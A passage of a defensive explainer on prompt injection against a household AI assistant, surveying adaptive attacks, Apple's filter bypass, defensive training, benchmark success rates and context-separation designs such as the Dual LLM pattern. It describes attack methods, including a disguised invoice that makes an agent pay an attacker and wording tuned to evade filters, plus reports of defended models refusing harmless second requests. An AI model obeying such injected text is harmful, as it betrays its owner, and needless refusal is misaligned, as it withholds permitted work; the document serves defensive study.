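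Someone might object that a stranger sending an e-mail has far fewer resources and much less information than these researchers. Nasr and colleagues assumed large computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. The stranger sees no confidence scores and may not learn whether the first e-mail worked.

Ma and colleagues tested an attacker who doesn't know which defence is in use and observes only how often an attack succeeds. Someone trying to redirect payments could estimate the success rate by counting the payments that arrive. A language model uses the earlier attempts to write a new one, for only six rounds per goal. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack, but the revised attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases. With ProtectAI, the success rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%.

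In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to pay a bill. In the fixed attack, the bill contains an explicit command to send money elsewhere, and PIGuard removes most of it. The revised version looks like a normal invoice and replaces the command with a notice that the payee's account has changed. PIGuard passes it on unaltered, and the agent then pays the attacker and reports that the bill is settled.

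The owner's requests also affect the risk. The revised attacks got past PIGuard and succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the text, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list, compared with 17.3% when the request specified the action and all its details. The first figure comes from only 24 cases, but the difference is plausible because an attacker's instruction on a to-do list looks like another task. Asking the assistant to deal with whatever the school wants would therefore be riskier than asking for a summary.

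Local models give attackers another advantage because anyone can download the same open-weight model and detector and test attacks on their own computer. Attackers can see the result of every test, and neither the model's developer nor the owner would notice the failed attempts. They would still have to guess the owner's system prompt and what else is in her inbox, so an attack that works in testing may fail on her system.

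### Apple's on-device model

Apple's phones and computers include a closed model with about 3 billion parameters and several of these protections. Apps send it the developer's instructions separately from the prompt, which can contain the user's request and other material. Apple's developer documentation page *Instructions* describes the model as typically trained to obey instructions over commands in prompts, and therefore warns developers not to put untrusted content in the instructions.

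Apple also filters the model's input and output. If the input filter detects unsafe content, the model never receives the request. If the output filter detects it, the app gets an error instead of the answer. Apple does not disclose exactly how these filters work, according to 9to5Mac's *Researchers detail how a prompt injection attack bypassed Apple Intelligence protections*.

The filters look for content such as violence, self-harm and sexual material. An e-mail that asks an assistant to forward a bank letter contains none of these. *A First Look*, a test by the security company CyCraft, suggests that this gap matters. In a trial version of Apple's system from June 2025, the model and filters together scored 99.5% for resisting requests for harmful content, but blocked only 70.4% of 196 attempts to override a rule in the developer's instructions. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model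 of similar size, blocked nearly as many (69.5%), and Llama-3.2-3B blocked 55.1%.

CyCraft then put important words in capitals, as Apple advises, and the share of blocked attempts rose to 76.0%. CyCraft calls this gain significant, but it is only 11 more blocked attempts out of 196 and could be due to chance. Almost a quarter of the attempts still succeeded. The attacker in this test was the user, like the visitor in the kitchen.

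RSAC's *Rotten Apples* describes an attack through material that an app reads for its user, such as a web page or an e-mail. RSAC, the organization behind a large security conference, wanted to make the model produce text that the filters would normally block. The attack used wording, found by an automated search, that made the model abandon the developer's task and follow the attacker's. It also disguised the forbidden words so that both filters missed them but the user could still read them on screen.

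Each test combined a randomly chosen developer's task, a forbidden sentence and a harmless passage from Wikipedia. The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 tests, so the true success rate is plausibly between about 67% and 83%. The attack got past the training and both filters most of the time, even though the attacker controlled only part of the text.

The test measured whether the model would produce offensive sentences, not whether an attack could steal data or misuse tools. RSAC notes that the damage in a real app would depend on the data and functions the developer gives the model, and on any further defences. The method of finding the wording is also relevant to open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights. According to Ma and colleagues, attacks of this type normally require that access.

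RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025. Apple strengthened its systems against it in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026. RSAC gives no success rate for the updated systems. Even if the change stopped this attack completely, a developer still would not know how the filters perform against a different disguise. Apple could send its fix to millions of devices, but an owner who built her own filter would have to hear about a new attack and write the fix herself.

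Such filters also block harmless requests. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer complains that the guardrail stopped an app from producing sports information that mentioned the snooker player Judd Trump, a name the app could hardly leave out. One complaint doesn't show how common such errors are.

Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a talk for developers, does not present marking or filtering as sufficient for an app that can take actions. It calls spotlighting a "probabilistic mitigation" because an attacker could word an injection to cancel its effect. The talk still recommends spotlighting, since some models may follow the markers more reliably than others, and shows how to put them around posts from a public feed before each completion. It advises developers to start with protections whose effect is certain,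 such as removing sensitive data before the model can read it, or having the app's code ask the user before a risky tool runs.

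## Stronger and specially trained models

Qwen3.5-9B, the best all-round small model in Xu and colleagues' study, still carried out 12.3% of the attacks, and neither warnings nor filters dependably lower that rate. The owner might therefore look for a better model, either a small one trained specifically to resist injected instructions or a much larger one that a company hosts on its servers.

To follow the rule "Send a message only when the owner has asked for it" reliably, a model would have to keep track of who wrote each sentence in its context. It would have to give the owner's words priority over a stranger's, however cleverly the stranger writes, and still use the facts in the stranger's e-mail. A model can be excellent at mathematics or programming without being able to do this.

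### Learning from pairs of answers

Preference training gives a model two answers to the same input and makes one more likely and the other less likely. SecAlign, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this to prompt injection. For the household assistant, one training pair could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | The owner's rules, her request for a summary, and the school's e-mail with an added command to forward a bank letter |
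| Preferred answer | A summary saying that the school wants the form back by Friday |
| Rejected answer | A call to the sending tool with the bank letter attached |

Let *x* be the input, *y*⁺ the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one. The usual method, direct preference optimization, compares the model's current probabilities for the two answers with those from before the training:

*m* = log [P_new(*y*⁺ | *x*) / P_old(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − log [P_new(*y*⁻ | *x*) / P_old(*y*⁻ | *x*)].

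It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss −log σ(β*m*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a positive constant. At the start, the old and new probabilities are equal, so *m* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the summary's probability and cuts the tool call's probability to a tenth, *m* rises to log 20, or about 3.0, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.05.

Any change that separates the preferred answer from the rejected one reduces the loss, whatever the reason. If every rejected answer in the training data acts on something in a tool result, training can reduce the loss by making the model less likely to act on any tool result.

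*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) found this reluctance in models with defensive training. In one example, a user wants a password changed. The original model fetches the verification code with its tools and changes the password. The defended model stops and asks the user for the code, although its instructions are to finish without help. A household assistant with this fault might summarize the school's e-mail correctly but refuse to reply with the child's class number, even if the owner had told it to do whatever the school needs.

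### Shortcuts in the training data

Defensive training can also teach a model to recognize superficial features of the attacks used in training. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of a Llama 3 model and Mistral 7B trained with SecAlign and with StruQ, an earlier method that puts instructions and data into separate fields and trains the model to follow only the instructions.

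In the training data for such defences, the attack usually comes late in the prompt. Li and colleagues therefore put two harmless exam questions into one prompt and counted how often the model refused each. The table gives the results for questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Model | Defensive training | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
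| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The trained models had apparently learned to ignore whatever came second. If the owner typed two requests in one message, the assistant could ignore the second. An attacker might exploit this by putting the command at the beginning of an e-mail, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

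Their evidence for two other shortcuts is weaker. They added words common in attacks to 113 harmless prompts. After SecAlign training, the Llama model refused 15.9% of these, up from 7.1%, but the Mistral model refused none. The much larger effects, up to about 50 percentage points, occurred in separate detectors, not in the trained models. They also report that the trained models do worse on subjects missing from the defence data, but the accuracy figures for this come largely from the same paired questions, so the position effect may explain much of the drop.

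The position effect is large enough to matter by itself, and it supports Ye and colleagues' view that models resist injections by recognizing familiar attacks. To address this, Li and colleagues suggest also training models on harmless examples that look like attacks.

### Training a model to answer as if the attack were absent

RAISED, the method that Dhouib and colleagues published in October 2026, uses such examples. The model that needs protection produces all of its own training material in four steps:

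1. It invents a small task with working tools, a user's request and a program that checks for success. The prompts for this step favour tasks in which a tool result contains legitimate guidance, such as the next step to take.
2. It attempts the task, and the software records the probabilities it gives to each possible next token.
3. It writes an attack and inserts it into one of the tool results, without seeing the user's request.
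4. A copy of the model learns to reproduce the recorded probabilities, sometimes with the attack in its context and sometimes without.

The loss at each token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*v*) log [*q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*)].

*q* is the original model's distribution without the attack, *p* is the copy's distribution, and the sum runs over the possible next tokens *v*. Suppose the original model, without an attack, begins its summary with probability 95% and does something else with probability 5%. With the attack, the untrained copy begins the summary only 60% of the time. The divergence is 0.95 × log(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.40), or about 0.33. If training raises the 60% to 94%, the divergence falls to about 0.001.

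Unlike preference training, this method also penalizes changes in ordinary behaviour, because the copy has to match the original when there is no attack. The legitimate guidance stays in the context in both cases, so the copy can't reduce the loss by ignoring tool results.

The main results are for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. SecAlign++, from the work on Meta SecAlign, is a later version of SecAlign that uses the original model's answers as the preferred ones. AgentDyn is a benchmark with longer tasks, where tool results often contain instructions the agent needs to follow.

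| Defence | AgentDojo: benign utility | AgentDojo: utility under attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: benign utility | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Spotlighting | 80.4% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 61.7% | 54.6% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

Both training methods stopped nearly all the successful attacks, which no prompt or filter had done without making the agent much less useful. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 39.5%, close to the 38.4% that Xu and colleagues measured for the same model, so the baseline seems reliable. SecAlign++ lowered benign utility on AgentDyn by 16 percentage points, while RAISED lowered it by less than 2. RAISED also worked on two larger models. In Qwen3.8-27B, which already resisted most attacks, it reduced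 the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 5.8% to 0.9%.

This is the most encouraging result so far for an owner who wants to keep a small model, but it applies only to fixed attacks that were not chosen for the model under attack. Dhouib and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot use the model's weights or probabilities. In a third benchmark, InjecAgent, attacks succeeded at most 1.0% of the time on the same undefended Gemma model that failed so often in AgentDojo. A low success rate may therefore mean only that a benchmark's attacks are poorly suited to the model. Dhouib and colleagues recommend using the method alongside access control and restricted tools, not to replace them.

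### Marking every token

Another approach changes how text enters the model. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. In an ordinary model, the word "send" gets the same embedding whether the owner or a stranger wrote it, and only the surrounding role markers differ.

Instructional segment embeddings add a second list of numbers that depends on the role. If E is the token's usual embedding and S is a learned list for its role, the model receives

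E(token) + S(role).

ASIDE embeds instruction tokens and data tokens differently, so "send" in a system message enters the network as something different from "send" in an e-mail. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For each data token, ASIDE groups the numbers in the embedding into pairs and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The rotation adds no learned parameters.

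An attacker can't forge this mark, because the software sets it on every token according to where the text came from. Typing a false closing marker therefore doesn't help. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, quoted on his blog a claim that language models have no way to mark how much privilege a token has. These designs answer part of that claim.

But the mark only shows where a token came from. Training still determines how the model responds to the mark, so it may respond correctly to most texts and wrongly to some. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, raised another objection in the thread *The security paradox of local LLMs* (2025). Processors can mark a region of memory so that the hardware will not run anything stored there. The commenter argued that no such mark can work in a language model, because the later layers mix information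 from instruction tokens and data tokens. The household assistant's model has to mix them, since a summary depends on both the owner's request and the stranger's text.

In practice, the owner would also need both a model trained with such marks and software that passes on each token's role. A program that first joins all the messages into plain text would lose the marks.

### Hosted models and small local ones

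A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so it can be far larger than any model the owner could run at home. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) compared two hosted models with three small open-weight ones. The models had to turn industrial documents, such as safety data sheets and customs papers, into structured records. The attacks were commands to ignore instructions, leave out facts, insert false ones, change the format or disclose confidential details. Each model was attacked in 600 runs.

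| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% |

The small models failed more than four times out of five. They were old by the time of the study, while the Claude model was recent, so the table doesn't separate the effect of size from that of progress in training. GPT-4o, which is closer to them in age, still did considerably better. The exact version of the Claude model is uncertain, because it appears as Claude 4.6 Sonnet in the study's list of models.

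False facts were the most effective attack. They got into GPT-4o's records every time and into Claude's 45% of the time. Claude's figure may be too high, because a program judged success by searching the output for traces of the attack. In one record, Claude wrote that it had ignored an instruction to change a price to $0.01, so a search for that price would find it. In another, its warning about a suspicious passage included the confidential number it should have kept out.

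Half the attacks came at the end of the prompt itself, where 73.2% succeeded, compared with 57.0% of those inside the document. A stranger attacking the household assistant can only use the document, so the table probably overstates their chances somewhat.

These attacks were simple and fixed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people revised their attacks after seeing the results. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 large models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

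The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, participants succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Participants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, so a stranger writing to an unknown household would do worse.

General ability did not predict resistance well. The correlation between attack success and scores on a difficult science test was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same science score, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that model family and training matter more than general ability. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more resistant, with attack success rates of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3% from most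 to least capable. Two families of small models showed the opposite pattern in Xu and colleagues' tests.

The competition included SecAlign-70B, a large Meta model that was preference-trained to resist prompt injections. Attacks succeeded notably less often against the Claude and GPT families than against the other models, including SecAlign-70B. Attacks on SecAlign-70B also succeeded more often after several thousand attempts, perhaps because participants kept reusing a strategy that worked. Near-zero success rates for fixed attacks, such as those for SecAlign++ on the Gemma model, may therefore not last when people adapt their attacks.

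### The newest hosted models

Developers of hosted models have since trained against attackers that improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to find successful injections, and whose attacks it uses to make its other models more robust. Indirect attacks, which are hidden in material that an agent reads, remain much harder to resist than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from this system, but on 3.77% of indirect attacks. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports results equivalent to failure rates of 0.01% on direct attacks and 2.87% on indirect ones.

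Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, also has a benchmark that allows 15 attempts per target. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives attack success rates of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan's newer tracker, where the rates within 15 attacks were 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model. So an owner should not expect an open-weight model to be resistant just because it is new.

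The ranking again depends on the test. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Luna resisted indirect attacks slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But on Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on Luna succeeded 43.9% of the time, more than twice as often as on Sol.

Some of the lowest published attack success rates are for a whole product, not the model alone. Anthropic measured a rate of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 alone as a browser agent and 1.4% with its improved safeguards. For the later Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, VentureBeat gives 7.03% without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but that result is for Anthropic's own software. Someone who connects one of these models to a home-made mail program may not get all of these protections.

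Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* explains that system prompts cannot solve prompt injection by themselves. Google therefore adds fixed rules outside the model that restrict which web addresses an agent can open or send information to.

### Rehearsing on the same weights

An attacker who can download a copy of the owner's model can test attacks on it in private and send only one that has worked. The competition results show how much this could improve the attacker's odds. Attempts on the Claude models succeeded only about 1% of the time, but when Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded on a Claude or GPT model and repeated them on the same model, at least half succeeded again.

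An attacker targeting a hosted model also has to practise, but the provider can watch for suspicious requests and close the account. Migdal (2025) makes this comparison in *The security paradox of local LLMs*, after testing gpt-oss-20b for the software company Quesma. Migdal tried to get the model to write programs containing a backdoor. Several wordings worked in 86% of 800 runs, and the best one worked in 95% of another 100.

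An attacker who has the weights can also search more efficiently, by calculating how a small change to the text would alter the probability of the desired tool call instead of waiting to see whether the whole attack works. Dhouib and colleagues rule out this access in their tests. If a developer publishes a model trained with their method, attackers can study that version too.

An owner who trained the model herself and kept the new weights private would be better protected, because a stranger could test attacks only on the original. Attacks developed on a weak model often fail on a stronger one. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. A private version may therefore resist attacks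 developed on the original but still fail against those developed on a stronger model. No one has tested this for a small model trained at home.

Open weights also matter after an attack becomes known, because a downloaded model stays the same until its owner replaces it. The competition's organizers published 95 attacks that work on the Qwen model but on none of the closed models. They gave the attacks on closed models to the companies that make those models and can update them on their servers.

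### How low the failure rate must be

If attempts are independent, the success rate of *p* = 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition gives a 63% chance of at least one success in *n* = 200 attempts (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

Gray Swan's results allow a check on the assumption of independence. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol are from Schneier.

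| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The formula overstates the risk, and by more as the number of attempts grows, probably because some targets are much easier than others. Suppose 10 of 100 households have an assistant that falls for half of all attempts, and the other 90 have one that never falls for any. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula predicts at least one success in 99.4% of households after 100 attempts on each, but the true share is 10%. An owner who doesn't know which group she is in still can't assume she is safe, because six e-mails to a vulnerable household would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

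The formula can also understate the risk, because attackers learn from failures or rehearse before they start. It is still useful for working out roughly what a given use can tolerate. If the owner accepts a probability *r* of at least one success in *n* attempts, the rate per attempt must satisfy

*p* ≤ 1 − (1 − *r*)^(1/*n*),

which is approximately *r*/*n* when *r* is small. The numbers of attempts and the accepted risks in this table are invented.

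| What goes wrong | Attempts per year | Accepted chance per year | Highest tolerable rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor gets help with a crossword | 100 | 90% | 2.3% |
| An e-mail falsifies a summary | 50 | 10% | 0.21% |
| An e-mail makes the assistant send out a bank letter | 50 | 1% | 0.02% |
| A company's agent pays a forged invoice | 10,000 | 1% | 0.0001% |

A good current model comes close to the first requirement. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, models broke a rule limiting them to one subject 2.9% of the time. The Gemma model with RAISED, at 1.0%, meets the first requirement, but its rate is five times what the second allows. Claude Opus 5's rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts is equivalent to about 0.13% per attempt if attempts are independent. That would be low enough for the summary but not for the bank letter.

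Showing that a model meets the stricter limits is also difficult. If *N* independent attacks all fail, the true attack success rate is below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence. Even a perfect score on the 929 pairs that Xu and colleagues used would only show that the rate is below about 0.32%. To support a limit of 0.02%, the owner would need to run about 15,000 attacks without a single success.

Those attacks would also have to be as good as the ones she will face. Willison (2026) makes this point about a series of 6,000 failed attempts. He thinks training makes attacks on the leading models much harder, but he would not rely on it where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might still succeed.

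### Whether to avoid small models

OpenClaw is the agent software in Android Authority's experiment. Its documentation page *Prompt injection* recommends the latest and best model for any agent that can use tools or access files. It advises against small or old models for agents with tools and for inboxes that strangers can write to. According to the page, a small model is usually fine for a chat assistant with trusted input and no tools.

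By this standard, the owner should not run the household assistant on an 8-billion-parameter model. OpenClaw supports the advice with the competition's results, which included no small models. Watson and colleagues' comparison is more relevant. The Gemma results with RAISED may be an exception.

Migdal argues that a local model protects privacy but is easier to trick, so running one for security can backfire. In *The security paradox of local LLMs*, a Hacker News discussion of Migdal's test, Willison replies that the difference in how easily models are tricked is not very interesting for security, because "you need to assume that ANY model can be prompt injected". He agrees with Migdal that developers need protections that work even after an attack has taken over the model.

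Migdal's test is limited evidence for a difference between GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, because it included only a few spot checks of GPT-5. GPT-5 seemed to resist the attack that succeeded 95% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, but another attack, which succeeded 43.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, also worked on GPT-5, though less often. The attack texts were also complete requests for a program, in the form a user might type. If they were sent as user messages, even a model that followed its instruction hierarchy perfectly could have complied with them.

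OpenClaw and Willison agree on more than their advice suggests. OpenClaw calls the choice of model the first and cheapest layer of protection, but tells users to use strict limits on tools to prevent any damage they could not accept. The model's failure rate determines how often an attack gets through, and the limits on its tools determine what the attack can do. Lowering that rate from 12% to 1% makes the assistant noticeably more reliable if it can only read mail and write summaries on the tablet, but 1% is still too high if it can send any document to anyone.

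A hosted model would also make the household assistant less private. For each summary, the assistant would send the provider the day's mail and the system prompt, including the alarm code if it is still there, even if nobody attacked. With a local model, the mail stays at home unless an attack succeeds, in which case it goes to someone who wants to misuse it.

Which risk is worse depends on the mail and on who already has it. Someone whose e-mail is hosted by a large internet company may lose little by letting that company's model read the messages. A doctor with patients' letters may have no right to send them to any outside provider. The doctor can accept a small model's higher failure rate only if a successful attack can't do much harm, which depends on the data and tools the model can reach.

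## Separate completion contexts

A program assembles the context for each of the household assistant's completions and can leave things out. A completion can't reveal a secret that is in neither its context nor the model's weights, and text that never enters its context can't redirect it. These limits don't depend on how well the model follows instructions, so they apply equally to small and large models.

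### Why leaving text out works

Suppose the program builds the sequence *x* without using the alarm code. Then *x* is the same for all 10,000 possible codes, and so is the probability of every answer *y*:

P(*y* | *x*, code is 0000) = P(*y* | *x*, code is 0001) = … = P(*y* | *x*, code is 9999).

A visitor therefore learns nothing about the code from the answer, however clever the question. If the visitor keeps asking, the model may still produce four digits, but they would only be a guess. The guess could be good if the owner used her birth year as the code and the context mentions when she was born.

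The same reasoning applies to a stranger's e-mail. If *x* is the same whatever the e-mail says, the e-mail can't make a tool call more likely. The text has to be completely absent because every token a model reads can contribute to its output, as *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) points out. Even a summary would make *x* depend on the e-mail again.

Separate contexts don't require separate models, because a program can load one model and run it over one context after another. The defence built by Xu and colleagues uses the same small model to plan the tool calls, look up data, fill in missing values and write the final answer. An attack that takes over the model while it reads an e-mail ends with that completion, unless the program passes some of the output on. If the owner fine-tuned the model on her mail, however, whatever it memorized would be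 available in every context.

### Answering visitors without the alarm code

The owner doesn't need a language model to remind her of the alarm code. She can sign in on her phone and have an ordinary program display it. The contexts for the kitchen tablet then contain the bin days and other facts that any visitor may know.

The code can still be useful on the tablet, for example if a neighbour who feeds the cat already knows it. The neighbour types four digits into a form, and a program compares them with the stored code without passing either to the model. If they match, the program starts a new completion whose context includes the feeding instructions and the owner's return date. The program should discard this context after a few minutes, or the next person at the tablet could ask about the return date too.

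A wrong attempt rules out only one code, whereas a truthful yes-or-no answer from a model can rule out half of them. If the form locks after five wrong attempts, a visitor who guesses at random has a 0.05% chance of getting in. No wording the visitor tries can improve these odds, because the program only compares numbers.

A game with several characters has the same problem on a larger scale. In a murder mystery, for example, one model might play a butler, a cook and a gardener. A developer might put the whole plot into the system prompt and tell the model to have each character reveal only what they know. This is another prompt-level control, and a persistent player could get the butler to name the murderer. The program can instead keep a separate list of facts for each character and give the model only that list when the character speaks.

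| Fact | Butler's context | Cook's context | Gardener's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study was locked at nine | Yes | No | No |
| The cook poisoned the soup | No | Yes | No |
| There was a light in the kitchen at midnight | No | No | Yes |

The butler may now accuse someone at random, but he can't give away the solution. The cook still can, because her completion needs to contain the crime for her to lie about it convincingly. The program also has to record who was in the room for each conversation. If the player tells the butler about the soup, the program adds this to his list, but it must not add what the cook said while he was away.

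### AirGapAgent

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, measured an early version of this design. Their agent deals with an outside party for its user, for example to book a restaurant table, and that party may ask for more personal data than it needs. One completion, the minimizer, receives the task and the user's personal data and selects the items the task requires. A separate completion receives only those items and talks to the outside party. The minimizer doesn't read the outside party's questions, so they can't influence its selection.

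They compared this with an ordinary agent that had all the data in its context and a rule to share only what was appropriate. The data described 20 invented people. In the attack, the question included a made-up reason for sharing more, such as an alien invasion in which only an honest answer could save the Earth. In the table, privacy is the share of inappropriate questions for which the agent did not reveal the data, and utility is the share of appropriate questions that it answered correctly.

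| Model | Privacy, ordinary agent, no attack | Privacy, ordinary agent, attack | Privacy, AirGapAgent, attack | Utility, ordinary agent, no attack | Utility, AirGapAgent, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 83.2% |

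The rule worked well against direct questions, but a single manipulated question defeated it more than half the time. With separate contexts, most of the data stayed private. The drop in utility ranged from less than one percentage point for GPT-4 to about ten for Gemini Ultra, because the minimizer sometimes left out something the task needed. The design lets the agent ask the user in such cases.

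The leaks that remained came mostly from the minimizer selecting too much, a failure the outside party can benefit from but can't cause. In a larger test with 26 items per person, the minimizer kept out 90% of the private data on average, but it let the user's age through in half the cases where the task didn't call for it. When the task description gave only a general area, such as "health" or "schedule", the share of private data it kept out fell from 89.6% to 56.9%.

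The second completion can still guess private information that it doesn't receive. In the experiment, it never received whether a person had pets when that was private, yet only 30% of the agent's answers to open questions about pets counted as refusals. The rest must have been guesses or refusals in different words. Some information is easy to guess, such as a person's name, which their e-mail address often contains.

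All four models were large and hosted, so a small model may be a worse minimizer. Bagdasarian and colleagues also used Gemini Ultra to label which items were appropriate to share, which probably helped Gemini Ultra's score. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) proposes a similar filter between an agent with a long-term memory and short-lived agents that do single tasks. The household assistant doesn't need a model to filter its data. Bagdasarian and colleagues reject fixed lists because an agent with many tasks and unstructured data would outgrow them, but a tablet that answers questions about bin days could use the same list for years.

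### Privileged and quarantined contexts

A program can withhold the alarm code from every completion, but some completion has to read the mail to summarize it. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing this work between two contexts. The privileged context receives the user's requests and can call tools, while the quarantined context receives untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs both and stores the results under names such as $VAR1.

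When the owner asks for a summary of her latest e-mail, the steps are:

1. The controller puts her request into the privileged context.
2. The privileged completion asks for the latest e-mail and names the result $VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the e-mail and stores it. Only the name $VAR1 enters the privileged context.
4. The privileged completion asks for a quarantined summary of $VAR1.
5. The controller builds a quarantined context from the instruction to summarize and the text of the e-mail, and runs the model over it.
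6. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and reports to the privileged side that it is ready.
7. The privileged completion asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller puts the text in its place on the owner's screen.

If the e-mail contains an order to forward a bank letter, the quarantined completion may try to obey, but it can only write text. The controller treats this text as a summary even if it looks like a tool call. The privileged completion, which could forward the letter, never receives the order.

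For the household assistant, this leads to three kinds of context:

| Context | Text it receives | Private data | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor's | Anything typed on the tablet | None | None |
| Privileged | The owner's requests, after she signs in | None, only names of stored values | Fetching and sending mail |
| Quarantined | One e-mail and an instruction | Only what is in that e-mail | None |

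The quarantined context should contain only one e-mail because its output can still leak data. Willison warns that displaying an image can send out private text contained in its web address, because the program must contact that address to load the image. If the stranger's e-mail and the bank letter were in the same context, an injection could make the model write an image address containing text from the letter into the summary. Displaying summaries as plain text, without images or clickable links, also prevents this.

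A more serious flaw in the pattern is that it can let an attacker choose where the assistant sends data. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send her phone number to the address given in the plumber's e-mail. A quarantined completion extracts the address, the controller stores it as $VAR3, and the privileged completion requests a message to $VAR3. If the e-mail is from an attacker, or quotes text from one, $VAR3 may be the wrong address, and the privileged completion can't detect this because it never receives the value. Willison called his solution "pretty bad", mainly because it is complicated to build and less pleasant to use. He later welcomed CaMeL, a system that checks in code where each value may go, as a way to address the pattern's flaw.

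### Six ways to divide the work

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes Willison's proposal as one of six patterns. All six follow the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|
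| Action selector | The model picks from a list of ready-made actions and never receives their results | Which listed action runs, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any results | The content of those calls, such as the text of a message |
| Map-reduce | A separate completion reads each document and returns a restricted result | The result for the attacker's own document |
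| Dual LLM | The privileged side handles untrusted values only by name | The values behind the names |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | The data the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software deletes the user's message once it has served its purpose | The query or summary made from the message |

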